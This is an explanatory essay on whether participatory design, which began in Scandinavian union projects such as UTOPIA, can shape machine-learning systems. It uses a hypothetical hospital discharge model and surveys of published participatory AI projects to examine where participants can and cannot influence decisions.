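# Participatory Design and AI: Whether It Carries Over and What Would Have to Change

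## What participatory design is and how a machine-learning system is built

Participatory design is an approach to designing technology, especially computer systems, in which the people a system will affect share in the decisions about it. Researchers and trade unions in Norway, Sweden and Denmark developed it in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices. They argued that workers had a democratic right to influence the tools and routines of their own workplace, and that people who know a job well can help designers build better systems for it.

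More recently, researchers have proposed the same approach for artificial intelligence. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which engineers fit a mathematical function, called the model, to recorded data instead of writing out the rules a program follows. Much of the system's behavior therefore depends on choices about data and measurement that its users never see, and a few companies build the largest models far from the people they affect. Researchers disagree about whether participatory design still works under those conditions and what would have to change in it. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what the Scandinavian projects did and at what stages developers make decisions when they build a model.

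### From the metalworkers to UTOPIA

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on computers at work. The mathematician Kristen Nygaard took it on with Olav Terje Bergo. Under the first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union officials would study a few production-planning systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, while local unions at four workplaces served as reference groups. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, an insider's account of the Scandinavian projects, reports that the union's people could not apply the findings to their daily work because the unions had never settled what they wanted from computers. The team therefore reversed the roles, so that local unions picked problems from their own shop floors and the researchers assisted them. Groups of members met at least twice a week for two to three hours, with homework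 in between. One group evaluated a production information system that its company was still developing, and another proposed a new layout of work on a main assembly line.

The best-known result was a set of contracts. A local union signed the first "data agreement" at the beginning of 1974, and the national confederations of unions and employers signed a central one in April 1975. Management now had to inform employees' representatives about computer systems "in a language that can be understood by nonspecialists" before carrying out its decisions. It also had to give them access to all hardware and software documentation. The central agreement also introduced the data shop steward, an elected workplace representative for computer matters.

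Much of this is still in force. LO and NHO's *Basic Agreement* (2018), the general agreement between Norway's main union and employers' confederations, keeps the steward and the access to documentation. It also lets representatives consult outside experts, with management's consent and normally at the firm's expense, and requires a firm to talk to the stewards before using a computer system for a new purpose. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025) extends the agreement to the end of 2029 and lists no change to these provisions. The provisions give employees the right to be informed and to be heard early, but the employer still makes the final decision. Sweden's codetermination law, in force from 1977, had the same limit. Employers had to negotiate before any major change but could decide alone if the talks failed.

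A locomotive repair shop in Örebro, one of four workplaces in the Swedish project DEMOS, which began in 1975, illustrates what that limit meant in practice. The State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system that split each repair into timed steps, down to crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Management put at least one union representative on each of its project groups. Ehn judged the representatives' influence there "more or less illusory". The technical discussions went on, but the question of how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda. The union then set up its own 14-member investigation, with the DEMOS researchers as advisers, and demanded a halt until the two sides reached an agreement on the system. Management officially accepted. Repair workers in new planning groups later proposed that teams plan their own work and that everyone learn the whole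 cycle, from dismantling an engine to final installation.

Ehn concluded that a union needs both a part in the design process and knowledge it has built up independently of management. He belonged to the research team and openly sided with the workers, so his reading is partisan. A later report on the railway, which he quotes, also credits the collective agreement and a new managing director whose ideas happened to overlap with the union's.

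By then the researchers had also found that, however good the agreement, the systems on the market left little room for alternatives. So in 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark started UTOPIA, a project to design their own technology for page make-up and image processing at newspapers. Five union members took part, according to *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 keynote by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues. The designers first described possible systems in diagrams of data and information flows, but the graphic workers could make little use of them.

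Starting in 1982, the team built mock-ups out of cardboard boxes, handwritten labels and slide projectors (Göransdotter 2024). A typographer would make up a newspaper page at an imitation workstation and could tell the designers that the screen had to be bigger, because page make-up requires a view of the full spread. He could also show them what he meant by cropping a picture, a skill he would have struggled to put into words. The design was easy to change because little money or programming time had gone into it. The designers, in turn, introduced technology that the typographers had never heard of. An empty box labelled "desktop laser printer" stood for a machine that then existed only in advanced laboratories. It reminded the typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they could discuss what a better one would do for them.

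UTOPIA's system had little success as a product. The supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights before finishing it. The project left behind its methods and a list of requirements that unions used in local bargaining. In *Designing Democracy*, Lundin (2011), a historian from outside the team, cites a 1990 observation that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries, though strong unions and favourable laws could explain that without UTOPIA. Lundin also doubts that the project could have taken place without its unusual partners, including government agencies, a state-owned supplier and a Social Democratic newspaper. Göransdotter objects that the union wanted tools for expert users partly to keep unskilled workers out of the trade, so one group's say in the design disadvantaged another group.

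### Principles, and two neighbouring approaches

Three principles from these projects recur in the later debate about AI. The people affected by a system should have a say in decisions about it, including what it is for. Designers should learn the participants' work while participants learn what the technology can do, which the literature calls mutual learning. Both groups should try out future systems together, in mock-ups or prototypes, before anyone commits to them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) adds that participatory design treats people as members of groups and communities, with conflicts that no design process can remove. The paper comes mostly from Aarhus University, where part of UTOPIA took place.

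Boredom also makes the principles hard to follow. Ehn admits that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they dropped out. As a remedy, he draws on the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who held that participation succeeds only if it makes a difference to the participants, someone is likely to carry out the results, and it is fun.

Two other approaches resemble participatory design. In user-centred design, the usual process in industry, designers study what end users need and later ask them to assess the designs, but the designers decide. Co-design is joint creative work by designers and non-designers throughout the process. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) note in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that co-design typically lacks the explicit political aim of participatory design and often concentrates on a particular product,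 whereas participatory design takes in the wider setting. At the newspapers, a user-centred team would have watched typographers work and tested a finished screen on them, while a co-design team would have invented the screen with them. UTOPIA did that and also dealt with who would make up pages in future, and under what agreement. All three approaches could have used the same cardboard workstation, so they can be told apart only by which decisions the participants were able to change, not by the method used in a workshop.

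### The making of a predictive model

A hypothetical hospital is short of beds and wants a tool to predict which patients can safely go home. Building it would involve the same steps as building most predictive models.

The first decision is which problem to solve. Managers, often with a software supplier, decide that the tool will predict whether a patient can be discharged safely. They could instead have asked which patients remain in hospital only because nobody has arranged care at home, which might have led to a different tool or to hiring a care coordinator. Nurses and patients seldom take part in this decision.

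Next the data team collects past cases and labels each one with its outcome. Hospital records have no entry for "safe", so the team needs a substitute, such as the patient not returning to this hospital within 30 days. By that definition, a man who dies at home may count as a success, and so does a woman whose daughter gave up her job to nurse her. The records are also incomplete, because they show how patients fared at home only if doctors sent them home. Data scientists normally choose the label, perhaps after asking a doctor or two.

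They also choose the features, the pieces of information about each patient that go into the prediction, such as age, blood results and earlier admissions. The choice depends heavily on what the hospital already stores. Whether someone lives alone may well matter, but they cannot use it if the ward never records it. A postcode is nearly always on file and can act as a rough marker of poverty.

Then comes the objective, the quantity that training will maximise or minimise. For a yes-or-no outcome, engineers commonly minimise the log loss. If *y* is 1 for a patient who was safe at home and 0 for one who was not, and *p* is the predicted probability of safety, the loss for that patient is

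−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

and the objective is the average over all patients. Confident mistakes are expensive: for a patient who came back, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 2.3 and a prediction of 0.6 only about 0.9. Every patient counts the same, so a group that makes up two per cent of the records has little effect on the average unless someone gives its cases extra weight. Engineers usually take the standard formula, and few people outside the team realise that there was anything to choose.

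Training is the most mechanical step. A computer gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the loss. Engineers choose the type of model, and their choice can affect everyone else, because staff can follow the reasoning behind a short checklist of weighted factors far more easily than the output of a large neural network.

The team tests the model on records it held back from training. Someone must decide what counts as good enough, and for whom. A high average score can hide poor results for patients who do not speak the local language, and these will go unnoticed unless someone tests for them. Data scientists choose the measures, and managers, sometimes with a regulator, accept the results.

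The model's output is still a probability, while the ward needs a recommendation. The decision threshold is the score above which the tool suggests discharge. Let *H* be the harm of sending home a patient who then deteriorates, and *K* the harm of keeping in a patient who could have left. Discharge does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pK*, which is the case when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *K*).

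If an unsafe discharge is nine times as bad as a needless night in hospital, the threshold is 0.90. At nineteen times as bad, it rises to 0.95 and fewer patients go home. No dataset contains that ratio, and a patient, a family carer and the person who manages the beds could reasonably disagree about it. Yet a developer often sets the threshold, or leaves it at 0.5, the default in much software, which amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

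At release, managers decide where the score appears, who may overrule it and whether patients are told about it. Many nurses and doctors first see the tool at this stage. Developers then retrain the model from time to time because patients and treatments change. The newer records already reflect the tool's own advice. For example, a patient who stayed in hospital because of a low score never had the chance to manage at home. The supplier or the data team decides when to retrain and which data to use, and they are not bound by what the staff agreed about the first version unless someone has arranged otherwise.

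Within this sequence, Delgado and colleagues separate decisions about the model (its type, features, objective and threshold) from decisions about the user interface, such as how a screen explains a prediction. This distinction is useful for judging projects.

### When the model comes from elsewhere

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is a large model that a company trains on very broad data and others adapt to many uses. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The developer gathers enormous amounts of text and trains the model to predict what comes next. In a further round of training, people compare or rate the model's answers, usually under guidelines the developer wrote, and the developer uses their judgements to adjust the model's behaviour.

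The hospital could have a language model read a patient's notes and draft a recommendation about discharge, without assembling any labelled records of its own. Its staff would still choose which model to buy, write the instructions, perhaps train the model further on local cases, and decide how to test it and what a doctor may do with the draft. Instead of a number, the threshold might be a sentence in the instructions, such as a request to recommend another night whenever there is doubt. But the supplier will already have chosen the original data and objective, for thousands of customers at once, and can replace the model with a newer version on its own schedule.

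Elmqvist and colleagues accept this division for economic reasons. Training a foundation model can cost more than a billion dollars, and they think no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale. They expect participatory design to have the most effect on systems built on top of these models, where local knowledge can shape the additional training data and people can negotiate how the system should behave. Their five case studies all concern such systems, so they cannot show what participation in developing the underlying models would achieve. Elmqvist and colleagues leave the democratic governance of those models as an open question.

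### Degrees of influence

"Participation" can mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to running the project. The classic scale for distinguishing these levels comes from city planning. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on urban programmes for the United States government, published a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. She regarded the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as no participation at all, since officials use them to win people over or to "cure" them of their objections. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but nothing obliges anyone to act on what they say. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which rise from partnership through delegated power to citizen control.

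Delgado and colleagues drew on Arnstein and several other traditions for a shorter scale with four modes, which they applied to 80 published AI projects. Designers *consult* people when they collect their preferences, for example by asking them to rank options. They *include* people when they have them deliberate about options that someone else has defined. They *collaborate* with people when those people help create the candidate designs. Participants *own* the process when they shape the procedure as well as the outcome, which corresponds to Arnstein's citizen control. For the hospital's threshold, consulting could mean a survey on how much worse an unsafe discharge is than a lost night. Including would bring patients and nurses together to debate three thresholds the developers had prepared. In a collaboration, patients and nurses might work out a different rule for people who live alone,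 and if they owned the process, they could also decide that no score should influence discharge.

Arnstein considered consultation by itself a token, but Delgado and colleagues present their modes as a description and do not assume that every project should hand over ownership. Their scale also starts at consultation, so it leaves out the sham exercises on Arnstein's bottom rungs.

A project can combine several modes at once. Nurses may collaborate on the hospital tool's screen while the supplier, without asking anyone, defines a safe discharge as 30 days without a return.

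## The argument over whether the principles still apply

In *Does AI make PD obsolete?*, Bratteteig and Verne (2018) considered which design decisions users can still take part in when a system learns from data. They concluded that the classic methods of participatory design (PD) remain useful for parts of the process, but that AI creates new difficulties because it changes unpredictably over time.

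Hossain and Ahmed (2021), in *Towards a New Participatory Approach for Designing Artificial Intelligence and Data-Driven Technologies*, list three of these difficulties and try to answer them. First, the effects of an AI system depend on statistics inside the model and on the training data, so designers cannot foresee them and struggle to explain them. Second, participants cannot judge a design idea during the project, because its results show only over time. Third, "use is training", so people have to be careful what they teach a system that learns from them. Hossain and Ahmed read Bratteteig and Verne's paper as an argument that participatory design is obsolete, but its abstract contradicts that reading. Bratteteig and Verne wanted users to stay involved, partly by acting out more elaborate scenarios of future use.

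Other researchers have added the scale of AI systems to the list. Some of these obstacles are new, but people who worked on large computer systems knew about others long before machine learning.

### Trying out a system before it exists

UTOPIA's cardboard workstation was useful because a typographer could tell from a box and a projected slide roughly how the real thing would behave. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) identified two reasons why this kind of sketching often fails with AI. Their evidence came from earlier research, their own design projects and their experience of teaching designers. The first reason is uncertainty about what the system will be able to do, which is greatest at the start, when designers are choosing between ideas, and shrinks once a working version exists. The second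 is the complexity of the system's possible outputs.

Yang and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels by how hard they are to design for. A Level 1 system, such as a face detector, learns from a fixed set of data and produces a few possible outputs. They see no particular difficulty in sketching or testing such a system. Level 4 systems, such as search engines, news feeds and automated email replies, go on learning after release and produce outputs too varied to summarise in a sketch. Simulators that follow hand-written rules work as prototypes only for the two lower levels. *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), Yang's doctoral thesis, illustrates the extremes with a tool that supports doctors in life-and-death treatment decisions (Level 1) and software that helps authors write (Level 4).

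The hospital's discharge tool would start out near Level 1. Nurses could test the idea by clipping a slip of paper reading "0.93" to a patient's notes and discussing who should see it and whether it would make a tired doctor discharge the patient too quickly. If the tool wrote a discharge letter instead, a paper version would show them only one of countless possible letters.

Yang and colleagues studied the work of professional designers, though, and even Level 1 is harder for participatory design than they suggest. The nurses cannot tell from the slip of paper which patients the finished model will misjudge. If the model does badly with people who do not speak the local language, the nurses will learn this only after engineers have trained and tested it. The tool also stays at Level 1 only until the hospital retrains the model on new records, when it begins to resemble the systems that are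 hard to prototype. The difficulty of the design problem therefore depends partly on what the hospital chooses to do with the model.

The best reply is to let people try working models instead of mock-ups. Elmqvist and colleagues report a trial in which pairs of professional designers used a prototype that generated visual concepts from a design brief. The designers welcomed its suggestions during fast brainstorming, when they wanted volume and variety, but preferred to rely on their own judgement in the later phases, a distinction nobody had drawn in advance. General-purpose models make such trials much easier than they were in 2020, since ward staff can put a few invented patient notes through an existing language model in an afternoon. Such a session still covers a tiny sample of what the model might write, and the participants cannot change the model as easily as the typographers could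 relabel a box.

Large projects had trouble timing prototypes well before this. In *Making Infrastructure*, Neumann and Star (1996) describe working as social scientists on the University of Illinois's online library of engineering journals, one of six digital library projects the United States government funded in 1994. They hoped to work in the Scandinavian way, with users and designers revising a series of prototypes together. But the prototype was a patchwork of unfinished commercial software, and its developers thought it too fragile for users to try. One suggested waiting perhaps six months. Neumann and Star saw that by the time the system was robust enough, the parts users might have wanted to change would be fixed, and only the surface could still be changed. Machine learning makes this worse in one respect, because developers have to train a model before they know what it will do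 with a given patient's case, whereas the library's developers at least knew what they wanted their software to do with a search.

### More dimensions than people can follow

A model may combine thousands of considerations, far more than the handful a nurse weighs when deciding whether a patient can go home. Hossain and Ahmed argue that how serious an obstacle this is depends on the method, and they accuse Bratteteig and Verne of equating machine learning with neural networks. Their counterexample is the *k*-nearest-neighbours method, which would score a patient by finding, say, the 20 most similar patients in the records and counting how many did well at home. If 18 did, the score is 0.9, and a nurse who doubts it can read the 20 files.

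They concede that other methods are much harder to explain, among them the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary separating two groups of cases. One version measures the similarity of two patients, *x* and *z*, by multiplying their measurements pair by pair, adding up the results and squaring the total:

(*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*z*ₙ)²

Multiplying out the square shows that this is equivalent to describing each patient by the square of each measurement and the product of each pair. With 50 measurements, that makes 1,275 quantities, such as age times blood pressure. The computer never needs to list them. The boundary it finds among them is hard to translate into terms ward staff would recognise.

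The counterexample is a weak defence of participatory design. Being able to explain one prediction is different from foreseeing how a system will affect a hospital, and the 20 files would not show what will happen when managers start using the scores to close beds. Hossain and Ahmed also accept that the objection may apply to large neural networks, the systems that now cause the most concern.

A stronger answer is that participants can decide what a tool is for, what counts as a safe discharge and which mistakes are intolerable without following its calculations, just as the typographers discussed a laser printer without knowing its electronics. Elmqvist and colleagues offer some support with a study of Wikinsert, a browser extension that colours the sentences in a Wikipedia article where an editor might usefully add a link, and leaves the editing to people. Editors formed a workable understanding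 of the tool without seeing how the algorithm reached its scores. But there were only five editors, and all had already been involved in AI development on Wikipedia.

Another of their cases involves people closer to ordinary users. High-school students discussed the language and norms of Hans Christian Andersen's time, then labelled the sentiment of sentences from his fairy tales and used the labels to train and test a language model. The exercise shows students how human judgements get into a model, but it would not let them trace a particular output.

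That gap matters most to someone contesting a decision, such as a patient who wants to know why she scored 0.88 and her neighbour 0.91. Few workers in the 1970s could have read a planning system's code either, but a programmer could find the rule responsible for a result and explain it, which the developers of a large neural network often cannot do. This is a new problem for participatory design, because mutual learning assumes that designers understand the technology well enough to teach it.

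### Agreements that retraining can undo

Suppose nurses, patients and managers have agreed on a threshold for the discharge tool. A year later the supplier retrains the model, and the same patients get different scores. The threshold has not changed, but different people may now be kept in hospital. Bratteteig and Verne concluded that under such conditions it is no longer meaningful to evaluate a design in order to judge whether a decision was right. They recommended discussing possible futures instead, so that designers could avoid the unwanted ones.

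If the tool also learns from its users, the nurses have a further problem. One of them might ignore a high score because she knows a patient's husband is drinking again. The system records only that she kept the patient in, and may learn to score similar patients lower. She would then have to consider how her decision will affect the model's later scores as well as what is right for the patient. Bratteteig and Verne thought that such awareness could make the technology less valuable to its users.

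The people in charge partly control how often a model changes. A hospital can keep a model fixed between versions, and an agreement can cover when to retrain it and on which records, much as the Norwegian agreements cover the use of an existing system for a new purpose. Elmqvist and colleagues therefore want participation to be continuous and call for oversight of every significant change to an AI system, especially in critical fields, but they leave the guidelines for this to future research. Continuous participation would also be a lot to ask of people, since most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring.

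Hossain and Ahmed propose "agile participatory design", in which users and activists take part in several phases of development and ally with sympathetic managers. Only the managers may approve a model for release. The two believe that these alliances overcome the problem of time. A sympathetic manager cannot foresee next year's results any better than the nurses can, but could make sure that someone checks them. Hossain and Ahmed answer the worry about use as training by saying that marginalised people are missing from most training data anyway and should help to choose it. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not help the nurse. They had not tested their method when they proposed it.

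Ordinary software also changes after people have agreed to it, but a programmer has to write each change, so a union steward with access to the documentation has some chance of finding it. Retraining a model can alter thousands of recommendations at once without anyone having intended any of the changes.

### The distance between designers and the people affected

In Illinois, Neumann and Star had difficulty finding out whom to involve because the system was not yet built and its intended users kept changing. When a professional society for computer scientists agreed to supply its articles, the intended users shifted from electrical and computer engineers to computer scientists. It was also unclear whether they would use the system in a library or in their own offices. One developer said of the team building the system, "We are all users."

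The developers also did not control their own product. The publishers supplied articles for free but refused to let the library display them unless the formatting met their specifications. Meeting these specifications required about ten improvements to a commercial program whose makers had to consider a mass market, and the team waited all summer for the first one. Neumann and Star concluded that nobody is in charge of a large information system and that there is "no overview to be had". A hospital that buys a general-purpose model is in a similar position.

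*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adds an economic explanation. Technology companies want products that spread to new markets at little extra cost, but participation depends on local people and circumstances, so it has to start again in each new place. A supplier may well pay for workshops while developing its tool with the first hospital, but it has a strong financial incentive not to repeat them at the two-hundredth.

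The same is true of any software that sells in large numbers. But a model also contains patterns learned from the first hospital's patient records, and these may not hold for patients at the two-hundredth. A page make-up system bought from another newspaper's supplier contained nothing learned from that paper's readers.

Elmqvist and colleagues cite a counter-argument by Young and others, who see the conflict between participation and scale as a matter of investment. Companies spent heavily to extend AI systems across many settings, and they would also have to spend money to extend participation. This argument shows that the conflict need not be permanent, but not why a company would pay to give up some of its control.

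### Recorded behaviour and joint inquiry

These obstacles reflect a disagreement about how designers should get to know the people they design for. Data-driven development relies on records of what people did. In participatory design, designers and participants investigate a situation together, and the participants may conclude that the designers are working on the wrong problem.

The two can conflict when a hospital clinic overbooks to allow for missed appointments. A clinic might have ten slots in a session and a model that correctly gives each patient from a certain district a 30 per cent chance of not turning up. If it books 14 of these patients, it can expect 14 × 0.7, or 9.8, to come. But if the patients decide independently, more than ten will arrive in over a third of such sessions, and somebody will have to wait or go home.

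Suppose the clinic asks patients and receptionists to investigate together. The patients explain that they do ring to cancel, but give up after half an hour on hold. The records don't include unanswered calls, so the model can't detect this, however accurate its predictions are. Managers had defined the problem as patients being unreliable, but the group decides the problem is that patients can't get through to the clinic. Letting patients cancel by text message might free the same slots without overbooking anyone. Overbooking makes people from that district wait longer, and if some of them leave before a doctor sees them, the clinic may record more missed appointments, which would make the model's predictions look correct.

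Joint inquiry can also go wrong, because people who miss appointments will probably miss the workshop too, and those who come may have missed appointments for unusual reasons. The records cover everyone with an appointment, and the clinic might find from its telephone logs that unanswered calls account for only a tenth of the absences. It therefore makes sense to use each method to check the other. But the inquiry can correct the model only if the clinic is willing to change the model's purpose, and a clinic that has already paid for a prediction tool may not be.

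A Danish project studied by Gyldenkærne and colleagues used patients' electronic health records to predict who would miss an appointment. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, recounts that the clinicians' way of keeping records suited their own purposes, but the AI system required a different one. The new procedure was ambiguous and distracted them from their main work. They had no way to get it changed, so they devised workarounds. Such workarounds can end up in the data for the next model, which then learns partly from people's efforts to cope with the previous one. Hossain and Ahmed report that Gyldenkærne and colleagues concluded that participatory design was needed to protect the interests of patients and clinicians when a hospital introduces AI.

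### Work, consultation and justice

Sloane and colleagues doubt that calling for more participation will help much, because machine learning already depends on a great deal of it. One of the three forms they distinguish, participation as work, includes everything people do, knowingly or not, that produces or improves a model: labelling images for a small fee, picking out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human, or carrying a phone whose movements feed a traffic forecast. Often nobody has asked for their consent or paid them. Gautam reports that more than 25,000 online workers helped build ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and that more than 45 per cent of them earned less than five dollars a week.

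In participation as consultation, designers bring people in briefly, for example through a workshop or an online call for ideas. Sloane and colleagues take much of their evidence from architecture and town planning, where some cities require workshops for approval and experts do not always take account of what people tell them. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides and gives marginalised groups a central place. Sloane and colleagues consider this very difficult for a company and suspect that "design justice" in a commercial setting is almost a contradiction in terms.

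They warn against "participation-washing", using people's involvement to make a project look democratic while those in charge keep control. To prevent it, they ask developers to treat contributions to a model as labour, with consent, a way to opt out and compensation, and to adapt consultations to the particular place and people. They also propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation, so that teams can learn from cases outside their own field.

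The category "participation as work" stretches the meaning of participation considerably. A person who picks out traffic lights influences a model but decides nothing about it, and paying them would be fairer without giving them any say. Still, the category exposes a weakness in claims that AI is participatory because millions of people contribute to it. In the Scandinavian projects, influencing a system and having a say in it largely went together. Machine learning separates the two because developers can collect people's contributions automatically and still make the decisions themselves.

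### Contesting the need for AI

Gautam thinks even well-run participation can serve the wrong end if everyone involved assumes the result will be an AI system. He calls this assumption "AI Realism", after the cultural critic Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. He uses "AI" to mean the systems that large companies are promoting, not statistical methods in general.

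From this standpoint he criticises the three roles that Bratteteig and Verne leave to users: developing ideas with some knowledge of what AI can do, making these ideas concrete by discussing values and visions, and evaluating the effects. He argues that knowing what AI can do steers people towards problems that AI can conveniently solve and away from institutional changes. When participants discuss values, they may agree on a system that needs far more surveillance than they realise. He also argues that evaluation during design comes too early, because the effects appear only long after release. He therefore proposes settling who will be accountable, and how, before development or release. The Swedish railway workers did something similar when they demanded a halt until both sides had agreed on the planning system.

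He also raises an obstacle that is not among Bratteteig and Verne's three. Personalised systems treat each user differently, so people adjust to their own version and find it hard to recognise a shared grievance. The metalworkers and typographers faced the same machines and could compare their experiences. Workers whose software gives each of them different advice would first have to discover that they have a common problem, which is a difficulty for an approach that started in trade unions.

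Gautam wants participatory projects to question measures such as efficiency, explore solutions without AI, and reveal hidden labour. To reveal this labour, he adapts the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of describing technology by the work it takes over from people, such as closing a door. Gautam suggests also listing the work it adds. Participants would fill in a "labor accountability card" with the number of people who labelled the data, their hours and their working conditions, and could note where users have to adapt to the system. At the hospital, nurses might record 20 minutes of extra data entry per shift, then compare the tool with hiring a care coordinator.

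Considering such an alternative takes little effort and would improve most projects, whatever one thinks of AI companies. Gautam's broader programme is harder to reconcile with the principle that affected people should decide. Researchers who start a project to resist AI have settled part of the question before the participants arrive, and some patients and nurses may want the tool. Gautam partly anticipates this objection by saying that exploring alternatives need not lead to refusal and can help identify where AI is really needed. He reports no trial of any of the three proposals and describes the discussion as at an early stage.

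### Five old principles and four new challenges

Elmqvist and colleagues are more confident that the Scandinavian tradition can be carried over. Their framework keeps five principles: mutual learning, democracy, exploring alternative futures, studying a system together with the tools and routines already around it (which they call "artifact ecologies"), and strengthening groups as well as individuals while treating technology as an instrument for people's work. They apply these principles to four challenges that they think existing participatory methods do not handle adequately.

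| Challenge | Why it is difficult | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation: adapting a general model to a task | Examples and instructions shape its behaviour only indirectly | Help select the examples, respond to outputs, debate what the system should do |
| Many kinds of data, spread over many services | People cannot trace where their voice, images or sensor readings go | Decide which data to share and for what purpose, and revisit the decision |
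| Emergent behaviour | The same input can produce different and unforeseen outputs | Keep negotiating what counts as acceptable |
| Human augmentation | Automation saves effort but removes chances to steer and to learn | Decide which tasks to hand over |

Their case from the toy maker LEGO comes closest to the old workplace projects. Quality-control workers there measure bricks, and workshops with them showed that many errors came from nearly symmetrical pieces that are easy to place the wrong way round. The researchers demonstrated several ways to project guidance into the workers' field of view. The workers rejected augmented-reality glasses and suggested ordinary computer displays. After further experiments, the team built a display into the surface of the measuring table. A camera recognised the brick and its position, and arrows showed where to measure. Workers using the prototype had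 less need to consult manuals and supervisors.

The workers helped define the problem and changed the equipment, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the case has "no deep democracy aspects". The case also lacks long-term evaluation, and the team had trouble getting access to workers because the factory was short of staff.

At a start-up selling very local weather forecasts, farmers discussed prototypes in workshops and one of them joined the advisory board. The company's maps looked blurred because they showed probabilities. The company realised that farmers, who were used to sharp radar images, might take the blur for poor quality even though the forecasts were more accurate, so it chose a design in between. Farmers can also influence how detailed the forecasts are by choosing where to put the weather stations, but the company owns the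 stations and the data. Much of this could be called good user-centred design, since the company made the final decisions. The better forecasts also favour large farms, which have more resources for using data.

Elmqvist and colleagues find that, across their cases, users often contributed substantially to identifying problems and designing interfaces, while researchers typically decided the type of model, its training and its objective. The fairy-tale project is a partial exception, because the students' labels directly affected what the model learned. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence that the old methods still work for identifying problems and designing interfaces, but much weaker evidence that they work for designing and training the model itself.

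They also argue that early participation saved the projects from expensive mistakes, such as building glasses that nobody would wear. This is plausible, but they do not compare any of the cases with a similar project without participation. They describe the cases as illustrations, not an empirical test. At least one of them already knew each case, every case had some participatory element, and none came from healthcare, finance or government services. Most of the team work within the Scandinavian tradition and admit that this biases them in its favour. They also accept that strong unions, social democratic government and relatively homogeneous societies made the original approach possible, and that prescribing it elsewhere could impose one wealthy region's idea of democracy on others.

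## What surveys of projects and practitioners show

Other researchers have tried to find out how often participants get to influence a model, which the five hand-picked cases from Elmqvist and colleagues cannot show. Some reviewed many published projects, and others questioned the people who run them.

### Eighty projects in 2023

Delgado and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory techniques. They excluded papers that only recommended or criticised participation, which left 80 papers from fields such as education, healthcare, public services and content moderation. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why the project involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part.

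All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only 8 gave them any input into the model itself. The number that involved people in settling the system's scope and purpose was also 8, and no project let participants rule out AI.

The zero cannot show how often participation stops an AI system before anyone builds it because, as Delgado and colleagues point out, these were "AI projects" from the start. If nurses and patients had persuaded a hospital to hire a care coordinator instead of building a model, there would have been no AI system to write a paper about, and the collection would not have included the case.

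In 68 of the 80 projects, the team asked people for their preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role play or storyboards, and 57 of those teams met their participants only once. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects. In six, the team found them through a relationship it had built with a community, and in three, community members were involved from beginning to end. No team invited participants to discuss early on how the participation itself should work.

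Many of the people behind these projects had wanted to do more. Delgado and colleagues approached 23 authors and interviewed 12: seven academics, three people from industry, one from a non-profit and one from the public sector. Some had to fit their projects to performance targets set by senior managers. Academics needed quick publications and money for their students, and a project that lasts one semester leaves little time to get to know a community. A researcher in social welfare noted that the systems in that field affect children, who cannot by law make the decisions. Often someone had already decided to use AI, so the only open question was how to deploy it.

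### People and models as stand-ins

Under these pressures, many teams used proxies for the people who would otherwise have taken part. Delgado and colleagues describe three kinds of proxy.

One kind of stand-in is a person who is supposed to know the affected group. In a project on educational robots, teachers played the part of children. Another team hired actors to play patients while it designed a health-counselling chatbot. An interviewee in industry recruited colleagues from the same background as the intended users, but admitted that technology company employees may be unusual in other ways. A teacher may know how pupils behave in class but not what they would want from a robot. Teams also tend to choose stand-ins who are easy to reach, so the method can exclude the marginalised people whose views it was meant to supply.

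Teams also put a user experience specialist between the participants and the engineers. The specialist explains the technology to the participants and tells the engineers what the participants want. One interviewee recalled that these colleagues had talked to the participants a great deal, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". The specialist may unintentionally leave out some participants' remarks. Mutual learning also suffers, because the person who writes the system's objective never meets participants such as nurses.

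The third kind of proxy is a model trained on a person's choices, which then votes on that person's behalf. Such models help when decisions are frequent. One team had about a minute to allocate each resource and could not ask volunteers to vote a hundred times a day. But a model reflects what people thought when they trained it. In that project, participants might begin by wanting resources close to their own homes. As they compared more pairs of options, they started to wonder whether poverty and income should count too. By the end many had quite different priorities, which a model fitted to their early answers would have missed.

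Researchers in participatory design criticised the use of people as stand-ins for others long before machine learning. A model that votes on someone's behalf is a newer problem, because it can make thousands of decisions before anyone notices that the person has changed their mind.

### Later counts, and why they differ

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) placed recent participatory AI work on Arnstein's ladder and reached a similar result. Most of the work informed or consulted people, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. Delgado and colleagues' scale starts at consultation, so some projects may have offered less participation than it could record.

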